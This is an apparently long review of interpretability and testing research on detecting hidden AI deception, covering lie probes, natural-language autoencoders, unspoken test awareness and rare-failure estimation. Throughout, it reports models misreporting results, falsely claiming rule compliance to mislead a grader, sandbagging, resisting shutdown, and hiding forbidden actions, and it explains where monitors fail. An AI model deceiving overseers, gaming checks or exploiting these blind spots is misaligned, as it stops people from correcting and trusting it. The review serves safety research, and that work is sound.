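A rule against phishing can work because a phishing message has to contain a request, but other harm may not be visible in the text. Suppose a company has a model check a program for security flaws, and the model replies "I found no problems". The reply is the same whether the model missed a flaw or detected it and left it out. The activations might differ, because in the second case the model has computed that the flaw is there.

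A text classifier could in principle learn when this model hides flaws, but it would need labelled examples of the model doing so, and nobody has those. A probe also needs examples, but examples of other kinds of lies might be enough if the model's activations have something in common whenever it lies.

### Probes trained on lies

Researchers build a deception probe the same way as a harm probe, but train it on honest and deceptive replies. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compares several designs, including linear probes and differences of averages. One design adds the question "Was your last response deceptive?" after the reply, fills in the answer "No" for the model, and reads the activations at the final token. The "No" is false only after a deceptive reply, so a probe may be able to detect a difference even though the word is always the same.

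The labels are the weak point. A false statement is a lie only if the model had the truth available and misled the user anyway, and nobody can look this up. Researchers therefore usually cause the deception themselves. They tell the model to lie, put it under pressure to lie, or train it to keep a secret. But a model that lies on instruction is doing what it was told, and its activations also reflect the instruction. A probe can get a high score by detecting the order to lie, which would be missing if a model deceived people on its own account. (Cheating on a task is easier to label, because the agent's actions are on record, and Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports probes that detect it.)

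*Rift* (2026) shows how hard it is to tell whether a probe has detected lying or only the format of the lies. Its linear probe, trained on a small Qwen model's lies about geography, perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But the lies on all three subjects came from the same template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template rather than a general signature of lying. A stricter test, which *Rift* leaves to future work, would train a probe on one format of deception and test it on another.

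Larger comparisons suggest that no single probe detects every kind of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) analysed 2,000 probes and found that the design of the system prompt, the instructions placed before a conversation, explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance. Training data, layer and tokens mattered much less. Selecting the best all-purpose probe raised the AUROC by only 0.032, while matching a probe to each type of deception raised it by 0.108. The second figure is optimistic because the matching used the test results. On synthetic data, though, targeted probes often beat the baseline when the type of deception was known in advance.

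*AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on agents that use tools under pressure. The AUROC was 0.979 for falsification, where an agent makes something up. The probe caught 57% of the deceptive runs with a cut-off that flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 19% with a cut-off that flagged 1%. Even the 1% rate would produce frequent false alarms in long tasks, because they have many turns.

The agents in that test were Gemini models, but the activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model that processed the finished transcripts. The probe therefore can't detect anything that Gemini computed but left out of its text. The labels also recorded what a judge considered falsification, so the deception was already visible in the transcripts. The method is useful for searching long transcripts for lies, but it doesn't test the case of the silent code reviewer.

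*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* comes closest to testing whether probes can detect intentions that the text does not show. Its probes did barely better than chance at detecting sandbagging that the models never mentioned.

### Turning an activation into a description

Investigators have to choose in advance what a probe tests for, and when they are looking for a hidden intention, they may not know what to choose. In May 2026 Anthropic published a method that produces open-ended descriptions of activations (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). It trains two language models together, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation h (the residual stream at one layer and one token) and writes a description z of under 500 tokens. The reconstructor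 receives only z and is trained to reconstruct h from it.

The verbalizer's prompt asks it to describe a vector and contains a placeholder where a word would normally go. The software inserts the activation there. The reconstructor has only the layers up to the one that h came from, and it turns its own state at the end of the description into an estimate of h. With AV for the verbalizer and AR for the reconstructor, training tries to minimise the average squared error:

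$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2,\qquad z \sim \mathrm{AV}(\cdot\mid h)$$

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained, which compares this error with that of always guessing the average activation h̄:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

If guessing the average gave an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error were 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7.

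A plain copy of the model writes nonsense when used as the verbalizer, because it was never trained to take an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore begin with supervised training. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists the features a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries from the activation at the end of each snippet, and the reconstructor learns to reconstruct the activation from the summary. This gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

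After that, the summaries are no longer needed. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from each one. Reinforcement learning then makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions like those that gave the closest reconstructions. The reconstructor learns from the same attempts. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting far from readable language. Anthropic's versions reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions still leave out 20 to 40% of the variation.

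The method requires a lot of computation. Reinforcement learning for the open model Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on sixteen high-end processors. Describing every token of a 1,000-token reply means generating about 500,000 tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. The method is therefore suited to investigating selected cases, whereas a probe can score all of an operator's traffic.

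### What the descriptions added to an audit

Anthropic used these autoencoders before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, and the most convincing result had little to do with harm. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, a distressed user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers suspected faulty training data, and later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. These examples are strong corroboration because they exist independently of the descriptions that led the researchers to look for them.

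In another case, closer to the question of intention, researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem and a code tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool, and a separate method that traces the influence of features supported this. Descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave the misreported answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. Their reading seems reasonable, and it also means that a monitor checking the descriptions for deception would have found none before the answer.

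In a training run of Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, the task prohibited macros (shortcuts that stand for longer code). The model used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True". Anyone who read the code could see that the line was false, but the descriptions added a motive, since they referred to misleading a grader.

To test whether such descriptions correspond to something the model uses, the researchers edited them. They had the reconstructor turn the original and the edited description into activations, and added the difference to the model's state:

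$$\Delta = \mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{edited}})-\mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{original}}),\qquad h' = h+\alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

Here α sets the strength. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose second line would normally end in "rabbit". When the researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, the line ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In another, a user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt showed that even numbers earned a reward. The model answered 42 without mentioning the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions made odd answers more common than adding a random direction did. The edit didn't include the word "odd", so it probably affected how the model represented the reward. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

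### Unspoken awareness of being tested

The audit's most important finding for safety concerns whether models recognise tests. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, its results are weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to find the cases where models suspect one but don't write it.

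In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle is going to shut it down and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 decided not to blackmail Kyle. Its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but one description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure awareness of testing more systematically, the researchers described 50 randomly chosen tokens from each response and had a language model check each description for references to being tested. They counted a transcript as aware if at least one of the 50 descriptions contained such a reference. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automated grader on 97%. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. Among 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using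 Claude for coding, two counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

Awareness of this kind was common on some benchmarks. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, reports Anthropic's finding that it appeared in 26% of problems on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in under 1% of ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

These percentages depend heavily on the rule that one description is enough. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, independently of the others, the share of transcripts flagged by mistake would be

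$$1-(1-0.001)^{50}\approx 0.049$$

or about 5%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a figure of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time, and recommend using the measure only to compare one set of transcripts with another. It can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test it found less than the model openly expressed, apparently because the 50 tokens seldom came from the short passage where the model wrote about it.

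#### How the researchers corroborated it

Nobody can directly observe whether a model thinks it is being tested, so the researchers changed conditions that should make this more or less likely and checked that their measure of test awareness rose or fell as expected. They compared tests with real use. They also computed a direction from prompts announcing a test. Adding this direction to the model's activations raised measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered measured awareness. Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. For instance, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to identify it. Measured awareness was the same or lower on all eleven, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

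This is good evidence that the descriptions track something in the activations, but weaker evidence that the model holds a belief. A verbalizer that only described the added direction would pass the steering test, even if the model did not use that direction for anything. The text of the realistic prompts also looks less like a test, so a text classifier would probably have passed that check too.

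Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that awareness can be measured in other ways, such as asking the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation. They prefer the verbalizer's descriptions because a model that answers such a question can put together clues it had not combined at the time, and might not answer honestly. They speculate that the verbalizer is less able to draw new conclusions because it has only one activation to work with, which seems plausible.

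### Why a good reconstruction can go with a false description

The descriptions contain many false statements. For a text about Korean history, one description named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were right more often than details, and that claims repeated at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. They therefore advise looking for themes and repeated claims. But they could check only claims about the text. Claims about what the model is planning cannot be checked this way, and may be more or less reliable than the rest.

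It is natural to hope that training would remove falsehoods, since the reconstructor has to get the activation right. A short argument shows why it need not. Let π be any change to the wording that can be undone, such as swapping "honest" and "deceptive" wherever they occur. If the verbalizer makes the swap and the reconstructor reverses it, then

$$\mathrm{AR}\big(\pi^{-1}(\pi(z))\big)=\mathrm{AR}(z)$$

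The reconstruction is exactly as good as before, although every description of honesty is now wrong. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues more generally that a sentence can identify a state without explaining what the state does, just as a shelf mark identifies a library book without describing its contents.

A complete swap is unlikely in practice, because both models start with the ordinary meanings of words and training begins from sensible summaries. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested for private codes by paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so the reconstructor relies mostly on the descriptions' meaning. This does not show that the descriptions are true, because a false statement can be paraphrased and remain false. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports a case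 in which reconstruction depended on the wording of a false description.

The summaries used to start training also do less to keep claims about a model's thinking accurate than claims about the text. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them without seeing any activations, by imagining what a language model would attend to. When a description sounds like an account of a model's thoughts, some of that style comes from Opus's guesses.

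An experiment in *how robust are natural language autoencoders* helps show which falsehoods training removes. The experimenters added the same irrelevant sentence about Carthage to every starting summary. Reinforcement learning removed it within 100 iterations, because a sentence that never changes takes up space and gives no information about the activation. The invented Korean chronicle, by contrast, helps the reconstructor even though it is false, because it would tend to appear when the text is about Korean records. Similarly, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting false but relevant claims damaged reconstruction more than deleting unrelated ones. Deleting true claims damaged it most, though the pattern was too noisy to verify individual claims.

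Researchers disagree about whether more training makes the problem worse. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat in Anthropic's tests on Claude models. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that unsupported details increased with training, even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting what a model would do. The two studies used different measures, and Chen tested Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, so both results may be right.

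Chen attributes part of the problem to the reward. The best single guess from a description is the average of all the activations that fit it, and very different sets of activations can have the same average. Suppose one description fits the states (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and another fits (0, 1) and (0, −1), all equally common. The best guess is (0, 0) in both cases and the squared error is 1, so both descriptions get the same reward even though they have no state in common. Chen's alternative rewards a description for narrowing down the whole set of possible activations. It kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of invented details.

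#### Identifying the right conversation

Retrieval tests have a similar weakness. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a related system by Chalnev whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, though linear probes classified the same activations more accurately than that system did. A summary of the conversation would be enough to distinguish it from other conversations, so a high retrieval score doesn't show that the descriptions contain anything beyond the transcript.

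### Whose knowledge a description contains

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two older ways of putting activations into words, on models with 8 billion parameters. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model that has had no extra training, while LIT trains a model to answer questions about activations. The questions were about facts, such as a country's currency. As a baseline, Li and colleagues gave the same kind of model the original text and the question, without any activations.

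| Average accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The baseline did as well as LIT or better, so success on these questions isn't evidence that either method reveals anything about the model under study. Li and colleagues then trained that model on biographies of invented people, which the verbalizer had never seen. When each person's details fitted their name, LIT named the right country 72% of the time, probably by guessing from the name. When they shuffled the details among the people, LIT's accuracy fell to 3%. With entirely made-up names and details, both methods scored zero, although the model under study had learned the answers.

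In the reverse test, the verbalizer knew about the invented people and the model didn't, so a faithful verbalizer should have found nothing. LIT still gave the "right" answer between 12% and 45% of the time, depending on the question. Some of this could be luck, because each question had few possible answers, but much of it probably came from the verbalizer's own knowledge.

These tests did not include Anthropic's autoencoders, which are less open to a mismatch because the verbalizer starts as a copy of the model it describes. Starting from a copy creates a different ambiguity, which matters for the autoencoders' best auditing result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the systems that score answers during training. The model had learned about these biases from documents describing a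 fictitious Oxford study. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because the study claimed that reward models prefer it. Investigating agents with access to the verbalizer's descriptions could find this root cause without seeing the model's training data, and sparse autoencoders did not reliably help the agents find it.

But the verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model, so it inherited whatever that model had learned about the Oxford study, and its descriptions could have come partly from its own weights. This hardly matters for an audit, since the altered model contained the knowledge either way, but forecasting requires evidence that the knowledge was active on a particular input. The agents also knew that the model was misaligned. The result depended on the layer, too. At a layer two thirds of the way through the model, the descriptions mentioned individual biases but never reward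 models.

#### Secret words

A fairer test of hidden knowledge uses models trained to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested 12 such models with verbalizers built for the original models. These verbalizers could not have learned the secret word from that training, yet their descriptions contained it at 14% to 27% of token positions. This is some of the best evidence that descriptions can reveal what a model is withholding. However, the hints are meant to help a player guess the word, so a person who read them might guess it too.

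In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) described how the altered model's activations differed from the original's, and recovered the word for most of their models. This method, like Shone and Dunlap's neuron comparisons, requires a trusted earlier version of the model.

Activation oracles are models that answer specific questions about another model's activations. They are more convenient than open descriptions, but the question can suggest the answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some of their own, simple rewording of the questions changed scores by up to 10%, and one oracle gave a confident but invented explanation involving brand names for a reply about electronic locks. The oracles also provide no measure of confidence in their answers. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli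 and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways of estimating that confidence on the secret-word task. The best was to have the oracle score each answer on a list of possible answers, but an auditor looking for an unknown intention usually has no such list.

An oracle's failure to find anything is not strong evidence either. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes blind spots, where the oracle fails to verbalise a concept that may be present in the activations. Some information may be hard for any verbal method to reach. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that models keep a small set of representations available for report, alongside much more automatic processing. The paper's technique finds concepts that the model is ready to verbalise, including some it never writes. A planted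 trigger might lie outside that set, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that a model may be unable to verbalise such a trigger even when other methods can detect it.

### One method among several

Before Anthropic's autoencoders existed, Neel Nanda, who runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued from similar problems that current approaches were unlikely to produce highly reliable monitors for superintelligent systems (*Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, 2025). His reasons were that the methods make errors, there is no ground truth to check them against, and it is especially hard to prove that deception is absent. The last seems the most serious, because even an accurate description that captures 80% of an activation's variance leaves 20% in which something could be hidden.

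Nanda doesn't think watching behaviour is reliable either, since a capable enough system could get around it. He doesn't expect any method to offer a guarantee. In a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, he said that "mediumly reliably finding deceptive AI is incredibly helpful", and recommended a portfolio of methods.

He also told Wiblin about an experiment in which models had resisted being shut down, which looked like self-preservation. A colleague of Nanda's only had to read their written reasoning to find that they were trying to finish a set of mathematics problems. The resistance disappeared when the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown mattered more. Nanda would still use activations to improve tests of behaviour, for example by changing whether a model believes it is being evaluated. Anthropic did this in its audit of Opus 4.6. On the three evaluations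 where the model had shown clear awareness of being tested, subtracting the test direction reduced both spoken and unspoken awareness.

Combining monitoring methods helps more when they miss different cases. Suppose a monitor that reads transcripts misses 30% of deceptive runs and one that reads activations misses 50%. If their misses are independent, both miss 15% of runs. If the activation monitor misses every run that the transcript monitor misses, both miss 30%, and the activation monitor catches nothing new. Karne's monitors for harmful requests tended to miss the same requests. Nobody has enough confirmed cases of spontaneous deception to measure how much monitors' misses overlap on it.

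In December 2026, Lindsey set out Anthropic's reasons for prioritizing activation monitoring, which are mostly that transcript monitoring is getting worse. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems have also attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators of such incidents want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, but the transcript may no longer show this.

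This makes a mediocre activation monitor more useful, but not more accurate, so it doesn't answer Nanda's doubts. The transcript monitor now misses 30% of deception, and an activation monitor that catches half of those misses would cut the overall miss rate to 15%. If models write down less of their reasoning and the transcript monitor misses 60%, the same activation monitor would cut the rate to 30%. That is twice the reduction, although the operator would miss twice as much deception as with both monitors today.

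## From one tested input to inputs nobody has tried

Activations exist only for inputs that someone has run through the network. If a monitor detects nothing wrong while an agent tidies one customer's folder, the operator still knows little about what the agent would do with another customer's folder.

A prompt that got a safe reply in testing can still get a harmful one later, because the model samples its replies at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five chat models 313 harmful questions. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each question, 74% of the questions got at least one harmful reply. For Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

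### What 10,000 clean tests can establish

Suppose a company picks 10,000 requests at random from those its users send, runs its model on each and finds no harmful reply. If the model's true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

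For 10,000 tests the bound is about 3 in 10,000. If the model handles 100 million requests a day, the clean result is compatible with up to 30,000 harmful replies a day. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but these tests can't show that. To bring the bound down to one harmful reply a day, the company would need about 300 million clean tests, equal to three days of traffic.

This calculation assumes that the judge or monitor checking the replies detects every harmful one. If it detects only a share d of them, the bound becomes 3/(dn). If it misses half, the bound doubles to 6 in 10,000, or 60,000 harmful replies a day.

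The tests also have to be independent, but test sets often contain many versions of the same scenario. Suppose the 10,000 tests consist of 100 scenarios with 100 versions each, and the model treats all versions of a scenario alike. The company has then in effect run only 100 tests, and the bound rises to about 3%, which allows 3 million failures a day.

Different wordings of a question can lead to very different behaviour, so testing one doesn't show how the model will respond to the others. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful questions without trying to make them more likely to get a harmful reply. For one question about spreading xenophobia, they estimated that Llama-3.1-8B had about a one in 8 million chance of giving a harmful reply. For the worst of 25 rewordings, the estimate was 28%. Probes can also fail on reworded prompts, so a monitor that worked on the original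 wording might miss a reworded version.

An even stronger assumption is that the tests match what users will send. Suppose 1% of real requests are of a kind that the tests left out, perhaps because they come in a rare language or at the end of a very long task. The tests say nothing about those requests, so in the worst case the model fails on all of them:

$$0.99 \times 0.0003 + 0.01 \times 1 \approx 0.0103$$

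The bound is now about 1%, or a million requests a day. More tests of the old kind would hardly lower it. Users change what they ask once they learn what a model can do. A model that recognises tests may behave differently in real use, even when the prompts look the same. People can also deliberately make activation monitors miss harm.

### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Ordinary testing is inefficient for rare failures because nearly every test comes out clean. Importance sampling makes the failures more common and then corrects for having done so. Suppose a model fails on one input in a million, and a tester manages to draw the inputs that trigger the failure 10,000 times as often as they would normally occur. About 1% of the tests will now fail. Each failure counts as only 1/10,000 of a failure, so the estimate is 0.01/10,000, or one in a million. If p(x) is an input's normal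 probability and q(x) its probability in the test, then

$$P(\text{failure}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[x\text{ fails}]\right]$$

The difficulty is in finding a q that favours the failures when nobody knows where they are.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating the probability of a rare "failure" in transformers with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random strings of, for example, hexadecimal characters or English words, and a model failed if its top choice for the next token was a particular target token. Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion strings of each kind to learn the true probabilities, and picked target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method was allowed only 65,536 runs of the model, so plain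 sampling would almost never have produced the target token.

One method uses activations to estimate how often a model would produce a particular token on inputs that nobody has run. It records the model's final state for a sample of inputs and splits each state into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, so n real states yield n² combinations, and 65,536 runs could in principle yield 4.3 billion. The estimate is the share of these combinations from which the model would produce the token.

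Importance sampling was more accurate than the activation method, and both were better than plain sampling. Wu and Hilton are still interested in the activation method because, unlike importance sampling, it doesn't have to find an input that triggers the failure. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that gives a particular hash is practically impossible, but you can easily estimate how often that hash occurs by treating the output as random. They also have in mind a deceptive model that misbehaves only when it detects signs that it is no longer being trained.

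Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, returned to the same small models and found problems with both approaches. Importance sampling often found no triggering input for the rarest tokens, so it estimated their probability as zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a safety team wouldn't have. The activation method overestimated the rarest events, because two parts of a state can be uncorrelated without being independent.

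Parulekar and Liu's own method approaches the rare event in stages. Let s be the target token's lead over its strongest rival, which is negative when the rival wins. The method starts with typical final states and keeps those with the highest s. It copies them, varies the copies slightly while keeping them plausible, and repeats the process with a higher threshold L until s reaches zero:

$$P(s\ge 0)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}P(s\ge L_k\mid s\ge L_{k-1})$$

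Here L<sub>0</sub> is low enough to include every state, and L<sub>K</sub> is zero. If each of six stages keeps a tenth of the states that reach it, the estimated probability of the event is one in a million. These estimates were less biased than those of the earlier activation method but more scattered, and some were far too low. An operator who worries most about underestimating a danger might reasonably prefer the method that tends to overestimate it.

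#### Estimates without running any inputs

It may be possible to estimate rare events without running the network. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) starts from a mathematical description of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes the distribution of activations. The method tracks the activations' averages, how they vary together, and higher-order quantities that measure how far their distribution departs from a bell curve. The result describes the activations for all possible inputs at once, which a monitor that reads one input at a time can't do.

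The rare-event tests used networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each. With enough computation for 5,695 ordinary samples, plain sampling gives little information about events rarer than one in 5,695. With the same computation, the method had a relative error below 30% for events 100 times rarer than that. But these networks were untrained and had random weights. Training gives weights a structure that the method doesn't account for, and extending the method to trained networks is an open problem.

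#### Rare replies to a single prompt

Most work on larger models has addressed a narrower question: how likely the model is to reply harmfully to one given prompt. Angell and colleagues make a less safe version of the model by adding a direction to its activations, much as Arditi and colleagues did to control refusal. They sample replies from this version and weight each harmful one by how much less likely the original model was to write it. Their estimates matched those from sampling the original model directly, but took only a tenth to a twentieth as many samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. They tested five models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4.

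The method works only if the altered model misbehaves in the same ways as the original. If the altered model almost never writes the original's most likely harmful reply, the estimate will usually be too low. A judge model decides which replies are harmful, so its mistakes also cause errors in the estimate.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, instead change the model's weights. They train a copy to produce the rare event more often, while penalising it for drifting too far from the original. The method can work without any examples of the event. They tested it on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and a version of Gemma 2 (about 2.6 billion), with events as rare as one in a billion. For the rarest events in their most easily checked tests, it was over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included.

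The estimates are still rough. On GPT-2, 95% of the estimates for events rarer than one in 10 million were within a factor of about 16 of the truth. An event with a true probability of one in 100 million could get an estimate anywhere from about one in 1.6 billion to one in 6 million. That is accurate enough to tell a remote risk from a daily one. But the researchers chose events whose true probabilities they could establish, such as the appearance of certain tokens, and it is harder to tell whether an estimate for a harmful action is right.

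### Forecasting the worst prompt among many

A company also needs to know how dangerous the worst prompt will be among the millions it hasn't seen. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by researchers at Anthropic, estimate this from a small sample. For each test prompt, they measure the probability that the model will produce the harmful output, even if it never does so in the test. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows as they add prompts. Their method assumes roughly that

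$$-\log_{10} p_{\max}(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}$$

where p<sub>max</sub>(n) is the probability for the riskiest of n prompts, and C and k are constants fitted to the ten riskiest test prompts.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a one in a million (10<sup>−6</sup>) chance of producing harm, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 (10<sup>−4</sup>) chance. The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from −6 to −4, and under the formula it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The riskiest of 10,000 prompts would then have a chance of 10<sup>−2.67</sup>, or about 0.2%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7%. Someone who sampled one reply to each of the first 1,000 prompts would very probably have seen nothing wrong.

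Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them, using prompts that asked for instructions for making dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast how risky the worst of 90,000 would be, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, 72% were that close, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. They also forecast how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to choose options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions, under many different system prompts. Their forecasts for the worst system prompt were off by an average of 5 percentage points.

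Most of the misuse forecasts estimated the probability that the model would write one fixed sentence, which takes little compute to calculate, rather than the probability that it would give useful instructions in any wording. A smaller test sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale keyword, and its forecasts were similarly accurate.

The longest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many prompts as the test, but using 10,000 tests to forecast a day with 100 million requests would require covering 10,000 times as many. Jones and colleagues expect the pattern to continue at larger scales, and it may, but checking this directly would take an enormous number of prompts. The method also assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. The researchers acknowledge that attackers will adapt to the model, but they did not test how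 well the forecasts hold up when that happens.

Angell and colleagues combined this approach with their own probability estimates. They estimated the risk for 30% of 7,725 reworded questions and predicted the highest risk among the rest fairly well. However, all 7,725 came from the same 309 questions and were split at random, so nearly every prompt in the remaining 70% was a rewording of a question that also appeared in the 30%. Predicting the risk of entirely new questions would probably be harder.

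### Proofs based on a model's mechanism

A mathematical proof can cover every input without anyone running them all. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, wrote such proofs for a one-layer transformer with no MLP, whose task was to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. A computer can check all 64<sup>4</sup> (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, but each additional number in the input would multiply the work by at least 64.

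The researchers therefore worked out how the model does the task. It attends more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to most. If this account is right, a proof can check the parts of the network separately, without going through every combination of inputs. The table gives averages over 151 models trained on the task.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
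| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check the network's parts separately | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use details of the mechanism | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first, but it guarantees less. It allows for errors on about 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, although the models got only about 13,000 wrong on average.

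The guarantee is weaker because the account of the mechanism leaves some of the network's behaviour unexplained, and a proof has to assume the worst case for every unexplained part. Suppose ten such parts each push the model's score up or down by 1. If they are unrelated, they will mostly cancel out and typically total about 3, but the proof has to allow for 10. Gross and colleagues identify this accumulation of worst cases as a key obstacle, and it should be much worse in a language model with dozens of layers.

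Harm is also harder to define than the largest of four numbers, and a proof needs an exact rule for what counts as a failure. Wu and Hilton suggest that another model's output could serve as such a rule, for instance by counting code as faulty if GPT-4 labels it as buggy. A proof about harmful replies could use the same kind of rule, but it would then have to cover the second model's computation as well.

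Later work has also used these proofs to evaluate explanations. Researchers turn an explanation into a proof, and a better explanation gives a stronger guarantee or a shorter proof, according to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which cites two such follow-ups. For now, this seems a more realistic use than certifying a chatbot.

### Finding combinations that a model will get wrong

Testers who can't cover every input could concentrate on those most likely to make the model fail. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, try to predict which combinations of concepts a model will fail on before anyone has written a prompt that combines them. They suspect that a model does poorly at using two concepts together when it represents them with similar directions in its activations, because the two then interfere.

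Take the question of when the author of *1984* was born. The researchers run the model on two simpler prompts, one about the author of *1984* and one about George Orwell's year of birth, and record the state at the last token of each. They subtract the average state for prompts of the same type, since otherwise the type of prompt would dominate the comparison. If a<sub>1</sub> to a<sub>k</sub> are the directions for the concepts involved, their interference score is

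$$\mathrm{CI}=\max_i\ \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\ne i}\left|\cos(a_i,a_j)\right|$$

Two directions with a cosine of 0.6 have a score of 0.3, and two with a cosine of 0.1 have a score of 0.05. Ranking combinations this way takes little computation. After one run for each of 1,000 concepts, a tester could rank all 499,500 pairs and write prompts only for the most worrying ones.

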